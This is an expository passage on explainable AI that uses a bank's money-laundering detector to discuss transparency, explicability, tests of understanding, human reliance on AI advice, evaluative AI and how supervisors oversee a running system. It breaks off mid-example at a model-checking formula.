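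Some philosophers object that a person cannot understand why something happened on the basis of a falsehood. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who does not understand why his house burned down because he blames vandals for a fire caused by faulty wiring. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, even though the theory is strictly false. Both examples are convincing because the man is wrong about the cause itself, while the errors in Newtonian physics are too small to matter for a bridge.

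The bank could apply the same test. Suppose it builds a small decision tree that agrees with its model on 95% of transactions. That may be accurate enough for a supervisor who wants to know what the model generally responds to, but not for a customer whose payment is among the other 5%. The tree may also fall short of Páez's own standard. Developers can build one just by observing the model's inputs and outputs, so the tree's mechanism may be clear but different from the model's.

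### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Transparency can also come in degrees. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three notions of it, which both Schwalbe and Finzel and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted:

- Simulatability: a person can consider the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
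- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training algorithm, for example because they can prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

Simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed to compute one output. In a balanced decision tree with forty thousand endpoints, a transaction passes through only about sixteen questions. An analyst could follow that path but could not keep the whole tree in mind.

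Decomposability rules out models whose inputs are obscure. A rule about "customer group 17" fails if nobody can say what the group's members have in common. Even a clearly labelled feature can have a misleading weight, because the weight's meaning depends on what else is in the model. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate flu vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

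Algorithmic transparency, the most mathematical of the three, concerns what can be proved about training. Training searches for the weights that produce the smallest error, and the errors for all possible weights form a surface. For a linear model this surface is shaped like a bowl, so mathematicians can prove that training reaches the same lowest point wherever it starts. Deep neural networks have a far more complicated surface, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that their training would work on a new problem.

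Lipton does not rank the three notions. Schwalbe and Finzel call algorithmic transparency the weakest, because a person may understand the mathematics without being able to run the algorithm in their head. A linear model with 50,000 features has the same bowl-shaped error surface as one with four, but nobody could work through its calculations mentally. The ranking therefore measures how much of a model fits into one person's mind, rather than the strength of the guarantee. An analyst who steps through one calculation checks a single transaction, while a proof about training also covers data that the bank has not yet collected. Lipton suggests that such a proof may give some confidence in a model that retrains automatically, which would matter to a bank that retrains every month.

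Later authors have also changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency, applying it to the finished model instead of the training algorithm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as a user's ability to follow how a model gets from an input to an output, provided that mathematical analysis can explore the model fully. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a model that finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies the term to the path from input to output.

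The shift matters because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is plausible under the newer meaning of algorithmic transparency, since anyone who can work through a whole model can follow it from input to output. It does not hold under Lipton's meaning, because a person can simulate a short list of rules even if the bank found them by trial and error, with no proof that another run would produce the same list.

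### A ten-rule list and a large neural network

Suppose the bank compares two detectors. One is a list of ten if-then rules about deposits, transfers and accounts. The other is a neural network with a hundred million weights.

| Term | Ten-rule list | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Yes | Yes, for anyone with access to the weights |
| Simulatability | Yes | No |
| Decomposability | Yes, if every feature has a plain meaning | No |
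| Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense | Depends on how the bank found the rules | No |
| Transparency, for Schwalbe and Finzel | Yes | No |
| Explainability | Yes | Partly, with added explanation methods |
| Interpretability | Yes, for people who know its purpose | Partly, if local explanations count as mechanistic |
| Comprehensibility | Only if people can also explore or correct it | Only with suitable explanations and a way to explore or correct it |

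The network shows that explicability guarantees little understanding. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that no human recipient could comprehend a complete model, even with its training data. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found even a partial view, a display of a model's architecture, both hard to understand and insufficiently detailed.

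The rule list does well on transparency because it is short. Lipton warns that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a network with a single artificial neuron as simulatable.

The definition in the last row of the table departs from everyday English, in which a system can be comprehensible without taking corrections. An analyst might know all ten rules and predict every flag, but Schwalbe and Finzel would not call the system comprehensible if it allowed no exploration or correction.

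### Three meanings of "explicability"

Outside XAI, researchers use "explicability" for two quite different things. In ethics, the term became prominent through *AI4People* (Floridi and colleagues, 2018). The paper compared six sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in total, and concluded that four principles from medical ethics covered much of their content: doing good, avoiding harm, justice and respect for people's autonomy. It added explicability as a fifth principle, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

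A bank could publish every weight of its model and still fail the explicability principle, because a list of weights doesn't show who is responsible for a wrongly frozen account. Floridi and colleagues see explicability as enabling the other principles, since people have to understand what a system does before they can judge whether it harms anyone or treats people fairly. The European expert group whose guidelines popularised "human-in-command" also adopted explicability as a principle.

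Critics doubt that explicability is a separate principle. According to Adams (2023), *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, they argue that the duty to explain already follows from the other four principles. For example, a doctor who must avoid harm and obtain informed consent must already explain the basis of a treatment. Adams answers that a principle does not have to be an ultimate moral norm. It can also mediate between general norms and the practical demands of a field such as medicine, as explicability does by linking technical requirements to ethical ones. Both sides agree that people should be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone accountable for them, so they disagree mainly about what counts as a principle.

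Researchers in automated planning, who develop software that works out sequences of actions for robots, call a robot's behaviour explicable if it fits what an observer expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, describe a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds or switch off the lights, but under some conditions its cheapest plan is to break the bulbs. They want the robot to choose the plan with the lowest value of

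cost + α × distance,

where distance measures how far the plan departs from the one the person expects, and α sets how much that departure matters. Suppose breaking the bulbs costs 2 and has a distance of 4, while using the switch costs 5 and has a distance of 0. With α = 0.5, breaking the bulbs wins by 4 to 5. With α = 1, the switch wins by 5 to 6.

The robot cannot observe what the person expects, so Zhang and colleagues have people label each action with the task it seems to serve, and train a model to predict those labels. One of their measures is the share of actions that receive a label. A ten-action plan scores 0.9 if one action serves no apparent task and so gets no label.

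Behaviour that matches an observer's expectations is not always easy to predict. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) describe a robot with several equally sensible routes to a known goal. Each route is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. They also use "transparency" as another name for legibility, meaning that a robot's behaviour reveals its goal. In planning, then, a robot can be explicable and transparent even if nobody can access its program. The bank's network could be explicable in the planning sense if it flagged the payments its supervisor expected, even if its supplier kept the weights secret and the XAI sense did not apply.

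### The understanding that each position needs

None of these schemes matches kinds of understanding to the three loop positions, but the tasks in each position suggest what people need.

The analyst in the loop needs some mechanistic understanding of a single score. Páez distinguishes knowing why from understanding why. A person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but may be unable to say what would happen if all human activity stopped. Similarly, an analyst who reads "six cash deposits" knows a reason for the flag. To understand the flag, they would also have to judge whether the transfer would still look suspicious if the deposits turned out to be a bakery's takings. Without the deposits, the model might not give a score of 0.50 (0.91 minus the deposits' bar of 0.41), because features can interact. The analyst also needs functional understanding,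 for instance that a high score marks a resemblance to past cases and does not establish guilt.

A supervisor on the loop normally needs only functional understanding. The supervisor knows what the model is for and how many flags it usually raises, and watches for departures from this, much like the observer of a robot. If the number of flags triples, the supervisor also needs some idea of whether the patterns the model relies on still hold in order to choose between suspending the model and moving the threshold.

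Recipients outside the loop differ most in what they need from an explanation. A customer with a frozen account wants to understand one decision and find out who is responsible for it, which is the accountability half of the ethical principle. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs mechanistic understanding of the model across many customers. A program needs the explanation in a format it can process, whether or not a human could understand it.

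### Felt and tested understanding

People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they wrote their explanations than before. This overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

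Part of the cause may be that people confuse the two kinds of understanding. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. People can ask "How does this work?" to learn either. The analyst can make the same mistake, because someone who handles flags fluently can easily feel that they know how the model produces them.

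Explanations can strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. One reason is that users generalize from local explanations to the whole model, a problem *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes in its review of earlier research. An analyst who sees three flags explained by many cash deposits may conclude that the model always flags cash-heavy customers. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants found explanations easiest when they understood the stated content well but misjudged what was left unsaid. A satisfaction survey among the bank's analysts would therefore be weak evidence that they understand the model.

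Prediction is a better test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The bank could show analysts the features of twenty new payments, hide the scores, and ask which payments the model will flag. It could then ask whether each flag would change if there were three cash deposits instead of six. Asking the same questions of a second group that had never seen the explanations would show how much of the result comes from the explanations rather than from experience with suspicious payments.

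In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), Heck argues that explanations of a complex world are always incomplete, so a gap in someone's knowledge is an illusion only if they are unaware of it. A wrong prediction therefore does not always reveal an illusion. Heck recommends that scientists expose such illusions through formal models and preregistration (recording predictions before seeing the results). At the bank, analysts could state how confident they are in each prediction. If two analysts each get twelve out of twenty right, the one who expected nineteen has an illusion of understanding, while the one who expected about twelve has only limited understanding.

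An analyst who has seen thousands of scores may also predict the next one well from surface patterns, without knowing how the model works. Páez would call this a functional generalisation with a weak basis, since real what-if reasoning relies on knowledge of the model. To distinguish understanding from experience, the bank would have to include in its test payments unlike any the analyst has seen, such as transfers through a type of account that launderers have only just begun to use.

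## Explanations for a person who decides each case

A test of understanding measures what the bank's analyst knows about the model, but the bank mainly needs to know whether the analyst makes better decisions. An explanation helps a person in the loop if it leads them to accept the model's right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have run many experiments on this, and adding explanations to the recommendations has usually done little to improve decisions further.

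### One payment from score to verdict

The analyst opens the transfer that scored 0.91. The screen shows the score, a recommendation to report the transfer, and an explanation that the six cash deposits and the same-day transfer abroad raised the score most. The analyst then opens the customer's file, which the model never received, and sees that the customer owns a bakery. That accounts for the deposits but not for the transfer. The file also contains an invoice from a foreign oven manufacturer for the amount of the transfer, so the analyst overrides the recommendation and releases the transfer.

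The analyst has made two judgements, one about the payment (is this money laundering?) and one about the model (is its score justified?). In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues that most explanations help only with the judgement about the model. A doctor who wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms is told why the AI made its diagnosis. Similarly, an analyst could know exactly how the model arrived at 0.91 and still not know where the customer's money came from.

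The order of the steps can change the outcome. In an AI-first workflow the person sees the recommendation at once, and in a human-first workflow they make a provisional decision before seeing it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments on both. People in AI-first workflows felt more confident and decided faster, but tended to anchor on the AI's answer. People in human-first workflows were less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but radiologists who worked this way also made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. An analyst with 72 seconds per flag will probably get an AI-first screen because it is quicker.

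If the bank retrains its model on the analyst's verdicts alone, the released transfer becomes one more example of a harmless payment. Because the training data omit the bakery and the invoice, retraining may change the model in the wrong way, for example by reducing the weight it gives to cash deposits.

### Correcting the model through its explanations

In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022) trace the practice of correcting a model's explanations as well as its answers to EluciDebug, a program that sorts emails into categories such as work and personal. EluciDebug shows which words it uses to tell the categories apart and how much each word counts. The user can raise or lower a word's weight, or add a word that the program has been ignoring. With ordinary feedback, a user could mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal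 but could not control which words the program learned from it. EluciDebug's users understood the program better and adapted it to their needs more quickly.

EluciDebug uses a simple model in which each word contributes separately to the prediction, so the user can change a word's contribution directly. A neural network has no single weight for "destination country" that the bank's analyst could lower, so newer methods retrain the model.

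Suppose the analyst agrees that a payment is suspicious but sees that the model relied mainly on the destination country. The analyst knows that investigators once ran a campaign against transfers to that country, which filled the training data with such cases. The analyst confirms the flag and marks the destination as irrelevant. The bank can pass this correction to the model in two ways.

The bank can change the training data, as in the CAIPI system. It adds copies of the payment with the same verdict but randomly chosen destinations. A model that relies on the destination will fit these copies badly, so retraining pushes it towards the other features.

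It can also change what the training procedure tries to minimise, as in a method called RRR, short for "right for the right reasons". Training normally looks for weights that make the prediction error small. The bank adds a penalty for relying on features that the analyst has ruled out:

total loss = prediction error + λ × importance of the ruled-out features,

where λ sets how much the correction counts. Suppose λ is 1. The old model has a prediction error of 0.20 and gives the destination an importance of 0.27, so its total loss is 0.47. A model with a slightly larger error of 0.22 that gives the destination an importance of only 0.05 has a total loss of 0.27, and the procedure prefers it.

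Teso and colleagues report that a few corrected explanations are often as useful as many labels. Corrections are especially useful when a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a watermark on certain images. Standard accuracy tests often miss this fault because the test images tend to have the same watermarks.

A correction can also do damage. If the destination really was a sign of laundering, the retrained model will miss launderers among thousands of payments that this analyst never sees. The analyst may also be correcting a fault that doesn't exist, if the explanation overstated the role of the destination. Teso and colleagues list eight design principles from earlier work on EluciDebug, several of which reduce these risks. Explanations should be faithful, users should be able to undo their changes easily, and the system should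 show the effect of each change. Other principles conflict, since explanations should leave out nothing important but also avoid overwhelming the user. No general method yet satisfies all eight. As a further safeguard, the bank could test every retrained model on settled cases before using it.

### Appropriate reliance and complementarity

Correction improves later decisions, but the analyst still has to decide about the current payment. A person relies on an AI appropriately if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Le and colleagues measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of correct recommendations that they don't follow.

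A person and an AI are complementary if they get better results together than either does alone. If a model that is right 80% of the time raises a bank analyst's accuracy from 75% to 79%, it has helped the analyst, but the two are not complementary, because the bank would get more decisions right by using the model alone.

A small calculation shows how reliance and complementarity are connected. Suppose the bank tests its analyst on 100 settled payments. Each has two possible answers, report or release, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. The model is right about 80 payments, and the analyst alone would be right about 75. The bank tries three explanations:

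| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right answers by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chart (accepts 90% of right and 60% of wrong advice) | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation (97% and 85%) | 77.6 | 2.4 | 17 | 3 | 80.6 |
| Explanation that exposes errors (90% and 30%) | 72 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 86 |

If the model is right with probability p, and the analyst accepts a share a of right advice and a share b of wrong advice, then

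team score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The team beats the model only if the analyst corrects more errors than they introduce. With the current chart, the analyst corrects eight errors and introduces eight, so the review does not change the score. With the explanation that exposes errors, the analyst corrects fourteen and still introduces eight.

The persuasive explanation is harder to judge because its value to the bank depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With it, the analyst and model together get 80.6 payments right, compared with 80 for the model alone and 75 for the analyst alone, so the team is narrowly complementary. The explanation prevents 5.6 wrongful rejections, but it also raises the number of model errors the analyst accepts from 12 to 17. It therefore does net harm if accepting an error costs more than 1.12 times as much as rejecting a correct recommendation. A bank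 that measured only how often the analyst agrees with the model would see agreement rise from 84 payments to 94.6, and might conclude that the explanation was a great success.

### What experiments on joint decisions have found

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021) was an influential early test of complementarity. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Kornowicz (2024) recounts in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that the AI's recommendations improved performance, but explanations did not improve it further. Le and colleagues draw on this and similar studies to describe a general pattern in which people accept more advice when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is right.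 The human-AI team then does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, much as with the bank's persuasive explanation.

One possible reason is that people don't give explanations much thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) used cognitive forcing to try to make 199 participants think harder. Some participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. According to Miller's summary, these measures reduced overreliance slightly compared with ordinary explanations, but overall task performance did not differ significantly. Participants also liked the most effective designs least. A bank that chose explanations based on its analysts' preferences might therefore reject the ones that prevent the most errors.

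Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested complementarity on a larger scale in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. There were losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Combinations also tended to gain when the human was the better of the two and to lose when the AI was better.

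In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) isolates the contribution of the explanations through a meta-analysis of 27 articles about classification tasks, in which participants choose among fixed answers. People who received AI recommendations with explanations outperformed people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who received the recommendations without explanations by only 0.09. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, these gains would be about five points and one point.

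Even the one-point gain in accuracy from explanations is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where the effect was not statistically significant. The effect of AI support as a whole did not shrink in the studies at lower risk of bias. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the fit between the explanation and the task probably matters more than its type. His figures cover only accuracy, so explanations may still help people learn over time or decide faster.

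*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental user studies and found similarly mixed results. Researchers attributed improved performance to better understanding and more appropriate reliance, and attributed failures or harm to information overload, confirmation bias and priming. Only a small portion of the studies measured outcomes such as task performance, and many used mock-ups instead of working AI systems.

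Two experiments in the review are directly relevant to the bank. In one, counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. This is compatible with Haag's analysis, which found no gain in accuracy from counterfactuals, because people who become more sceptical may also reject more correct advice. In the other, a large amount of information made it harder for people to notice a model's errors, even if they could predict its behaviour. An analyst could therefore score perfectly on a prediction test and still accept a mistaken flag.

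In a recent experiment, evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that AI recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. When the AI also gave a narrative explanation, the evaluators followed its advice more often but did not decide better, and they became less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. The experiment suggests that before a bank replaces its charts with fluent written explanations, which are now easy to generate, it should check how often analysts accept wrong advice with each version.

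Despite these averages, Haag found considerable variation between studies, so some explanations may well help a person in the loop with some tasks. But a bank cannot assume that adding an explanation to a recommendation will make its analyst a better check on the model.

### Evidence for and against, instead of a recommendation

Miller concludes from such results that the recommendation itself is part of the problem. He compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Most explainable AI works like Bluster. Its recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and its explanation gives them more reasons to stay with it.

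Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, helps people test their own hypotheses. In his example, a doctor has to choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The tool narrows these to three without ranking them. The doctor picks one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and the tool lists the evidence for and against it. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine other diagnoses in the same way before making the final decision. Miller calls this "machine-in-the-loop" because the person directs the process and the machine provides feedback on it.

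The proposal draws on research into expert decision-making. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Ordinary explanations make it harder to test a recommendation this way because they typically leave out the evidence against it.

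Le and colleagues turned the idea into a formula using a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x,

weight of evidence = log [P(x if h is true) ÷ P(x if h is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that, among the payments that reach the bank's analyst, 30% of laundering cases but only 3% of the others involve six cash deposits in a week. The deposits are then ten times as common in laundering cases, so their weight is log 10, or about 2.3. If 10% of laundering cases and 40% of the others involve an account as old as this one, the weight of the account's age is log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the two features are independent, the weights add up to 0.9, which supports laundering.

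A total weight of 0.9 multiplies the odds of laundering by 2.5, but that does not make laundering likely. If one in ten payments that reach the analyst is laundering, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%. An analyst who saw only the evidence might report the payment, so the bank would also have to show how common laundering is. Le and colleagues did not have this problem because their data contained equal numbers of cases for each answer.

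In a test of the approach, 302 people without special expertise judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction. The Brier score in the table measures how far the participants' stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

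| What participants saw | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Participants who saw the evidence for every price followed far fewer errors, made the best judgements overall, and took no longer than the others. In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those with evidence for every price used it more often, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. However, the evidence misled them when it was wrong. The correct price for one house was high, but all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, so everyone in that group chose medium.

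The favourable result depends partly on the choice of houses. The AI was wrong about six of the 12, far more often than most organisations would tolerate, so any design that made people follow it less would tend to improve their scores. If the same rates of reliance held in a task with two answers, participants with evidence for every hypothesis would score 61% at the study's 50% AI accuracy, and those with a prediction would score 54%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the scores would be 70% and 71%. The two groups would score the same at an AI accuracy of about 76%. These estimates are rough, because people might rely on a better AI differently, but they show that reducing overreliance does not always improve decisions.

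Kornowicz's own experiment had less favourable results. His 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The AI, a simple statistical model, would have classified 15 of the 20 people in the study correctly. Participants worked without help, with a recommendation, with SHAP-based evidence, with both, or with evidence they could open by clicking a button, the version closest to Miller's proposal. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.17 with only a recommendation to 0.23 with evidence on request, but the differences were not statistically significant. Groups that received evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for those without it.

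Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence looked at both sides every time. When participants described how they had decided, those with any kind of AI support mentioned about two or fewer of the characteristics on average, compared with three in the group without support. Kornowicz suspects that participants with AI support had handed over part of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI should prevent.

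Two differences between the experiments may explain their results. Le and colleagues offered three answers and displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz offered two and, in the version he was testing, put most of the evidence behind buttons. With only two answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the participant learns little more than an ordinary attribution chart would show. The bank could avoid this by giving the analyst more than two hypotheses, such as laundering, an ordinary cash business, and a customer sending money to a fraudster.

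Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions made by accountable people with time to explore, and neither experiment tested such people. *Visual Evaluative AI*, a tool from 2024, comes closer to his example by showing the evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz wrote that nobody had yet tested such a tool on users. Miller accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, that weighing it takes effort, and that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. An analyst with 400 flags a day makes decisions at scale, so evaluative AI would better suit the bank's investigators, who may spend a week on a case before they report a customer.

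### What a reviewer adds to a far more accurate AI

All these designs depend on the person catching enough of the AI's errors to justify their involvement, which becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose the bank's model becomes right in 99 of 100 cases, and the analyst still accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the same rates that raised the score from 80 to 86 in the earlier example. The analyst now corrects 0.7 errors per 100 payments but rejects 9.9 right answers, so the team scores 89.8, about nine points below the model alone. To match the model, the analyst would have to reject fewer than one in 140 right recommendations.

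Medicine may be close to this situation. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The gap would probably be smaller in a hospital, where specialists would take on many of the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

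The results compare the AI alone with physicians alone, so they don't measure how well the two would do together. A rough calculation suggests that a physician reviewing the AI's diagnoses would have little room for error. Out of 100 very hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. A generalist who rejects half of these wrong diagnoses still has to find the right one among many possibilities. If they succeed 36% of the time, they correct about three of the 17. The review therefore does more harm than good if they also reject more than about three of the AI's 83 right diagnoses. Even this is optimistic, since the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for physicians too.

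Doctors also don't automatically benefit from a better AI. Kornowicz cites a study by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which the AI did up to 15.5 percentage points better than people working without it, but people who used it did not necessarily improve. They may have rejected advice they should have accepted.

A reviewer can still contribute if they have information the AI lacks. The bakery's invoice was in the customer's file but not among the model's four features, so a more accurate model using the same features would still have missed it. An explanation helps here by showing the analyst what information the model used, and therefore what it could not have used. The analyst has this advantage only until the bank connects the files to the model.

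An organisation may also want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A patient may want a doctor to weigh the risks of a treatment with them, and a bank may want a named employee to answer for each report to the authorities. These reasons are legitimate, but the organisation should still measure how many right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If an analyst's review turns nine right answers in every hundred into wrong ones, the customers whose payments are wrongly stopped are harmed for the sake of that accountability.

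The bank could have the analyst review only some kinds of payment. To choose them, it could measure how many errors the analyst corrects and how many they introduce for each kind. The analyst might improve decisions about small businesses, whose files contain invoices and tax records, but make decisions about salary payments worse. The bank could then keep the analyst in the loop for small businesses and let the model handle salary payments under supervision. This would also give the analyst more than 72 seconds for each remaining case.

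## Explanations for a person who supervises a running system

If the bank lets its model handle salary payments by itself, the supervisor's work is very different from the analyst's. On payday the model may score 200,000 payments in an hour, and the supervisor should nearly always let it run. Suspending it at the wrong moment either delays wages or lets payments through unchecked. An explanation helps if it leads the supervisor to intervene when, and only when, the system is going wrong.

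### From the alert back to automatic running

At 9:10 on payday, the number of salary payments put on hold rises from 40 to 120 an hour, and the dashboard shows an alert. The supervisor has to diagnose the problem, intervene, and then return the system to automatic running, and needs different information for each step.

An alert to the supervisor should show what has changed, by how much, and whether it is getting worse. In a payment system, for example, "120 holds an hour, normally 40, still rising" is enough. A SHAP chart for a single payment would only slow the supervisor down.

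To diagnose the problem, the supervisor has to find out where the extra holds come from. The dashboard shows that the destination country now adds much more to the scores than it did last week, and that 75 of the 80 additional holds concern one employer, which has started paying wages through a provider abroad. Either the employer has changed its payroll provider or a criminal has taken over its account. The supervisor can't tell which from the dashboard but can find out with a phone call.

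If the employer confirms the change, the supervisor needs to know what each possible intervention would do. Suspending the model, the equivalent of the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, would release every payment on hold and leave later ones unchecked. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 might release 70 of the employer's payments and 15 unrelated ones. Exempting this employer would release only its payments.

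Before returning the system to automatic operation, the supervisor needs evidence that the cause of the problem has gone and a record of what passed unchecked in the meantime. This step is easy to neglect because the alert has stopped by then. If nobody removes the exemption after the bank retrains the model, a criminal who later takes over the employer's account can use that exemption.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners who secure industrial control systems, which run processes such as water treatment and power distribution. Their tasks included raising alarms about anomalies and coordinating the operators' response. AI can detect attacks on these systems, but few operators use it. One obstacle is diagnosis, because neural networks that detect anomalies cannot pinpoint the component responsible, according to Communications of the ACM. The magazine describes a system by Venugopalan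 and colleagues that adds an explanation method after the detector to analyse the cause of each alarm.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study operators call their grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's widely used model from 1995 divides it into three levels:

- Perception: noticing the relevant facts. The supervisor sees that holds have tripled.
- Comprehension: understanding what those facts mean together. The supervisor realises that one employer's new payroll provider accounts for nearly all of the increase.
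- Projection: anticipating what will happen next. The supervisor expects another 300 holds at noon, when the employer pays its second group of staff.

Feature attributions mainly help with comprehension. They don't help a supervisor who never noticed the change, and they are of little use for predicting the situation at noon, because they describe scores the model has already given. To help with projection, the dashboard could run the model on the payments scheduled for the rest of the day and show how many it would hold.

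Supervisors can lose situation awareness because the system usually works. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lists complacency, excessive trust and "automation surprises" among the consequences of working with automation, and distinguishes two kinds of assistance. Soft protection warns people and explains the hazard but leaves the action to them, so it can fail when someone with poor situation awareness overrides it. Hard protection takes control to prevent a dangerous action, but operators who don't know the system well may respond unexpectedly.

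A red banner on the bank's dashboard would be soft protection, while software that suspends the model at 500 holds an hour would be hard protection. The software would act faster than any supervisor, but a supervisor returning from lunch would have to work out why the model had stopped before restarting it.

### When an explanation is worth the delay

"Explanations are not free", as CERRE puts it, because they take up people's time and computing resources. For a supervisor, time is often the larger cost. Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, developed a way to calculate whether an explanation is worth it. They studied self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running, under an operator who can intervene in questionable decisions. They describe an explanation by three things:

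- its content, meaning the information it gives the operator;
- its effect, meaning how it changes the operator's understanding of the system and confidence in its decisions;
- its cost, which includes delayed action and the possibility that the operator makes a bad judgement.

The software then treats explaining as one of the actions it can choose, and explains only when this improves the expected overall result.

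To make the choice, Li and colleagues use probabilistic model checking. An engineer describes the system and its operator as a set of states, such as "alert open, operator reading", with probabilities of moving from one state to another and a reward or cost for what happens along the way. A program called a model checker then analyses all the courses of events that the description allows. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives an example of the kind of question it can answer:

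⟨⟨a⟩⟩ Rmax=? [F success]

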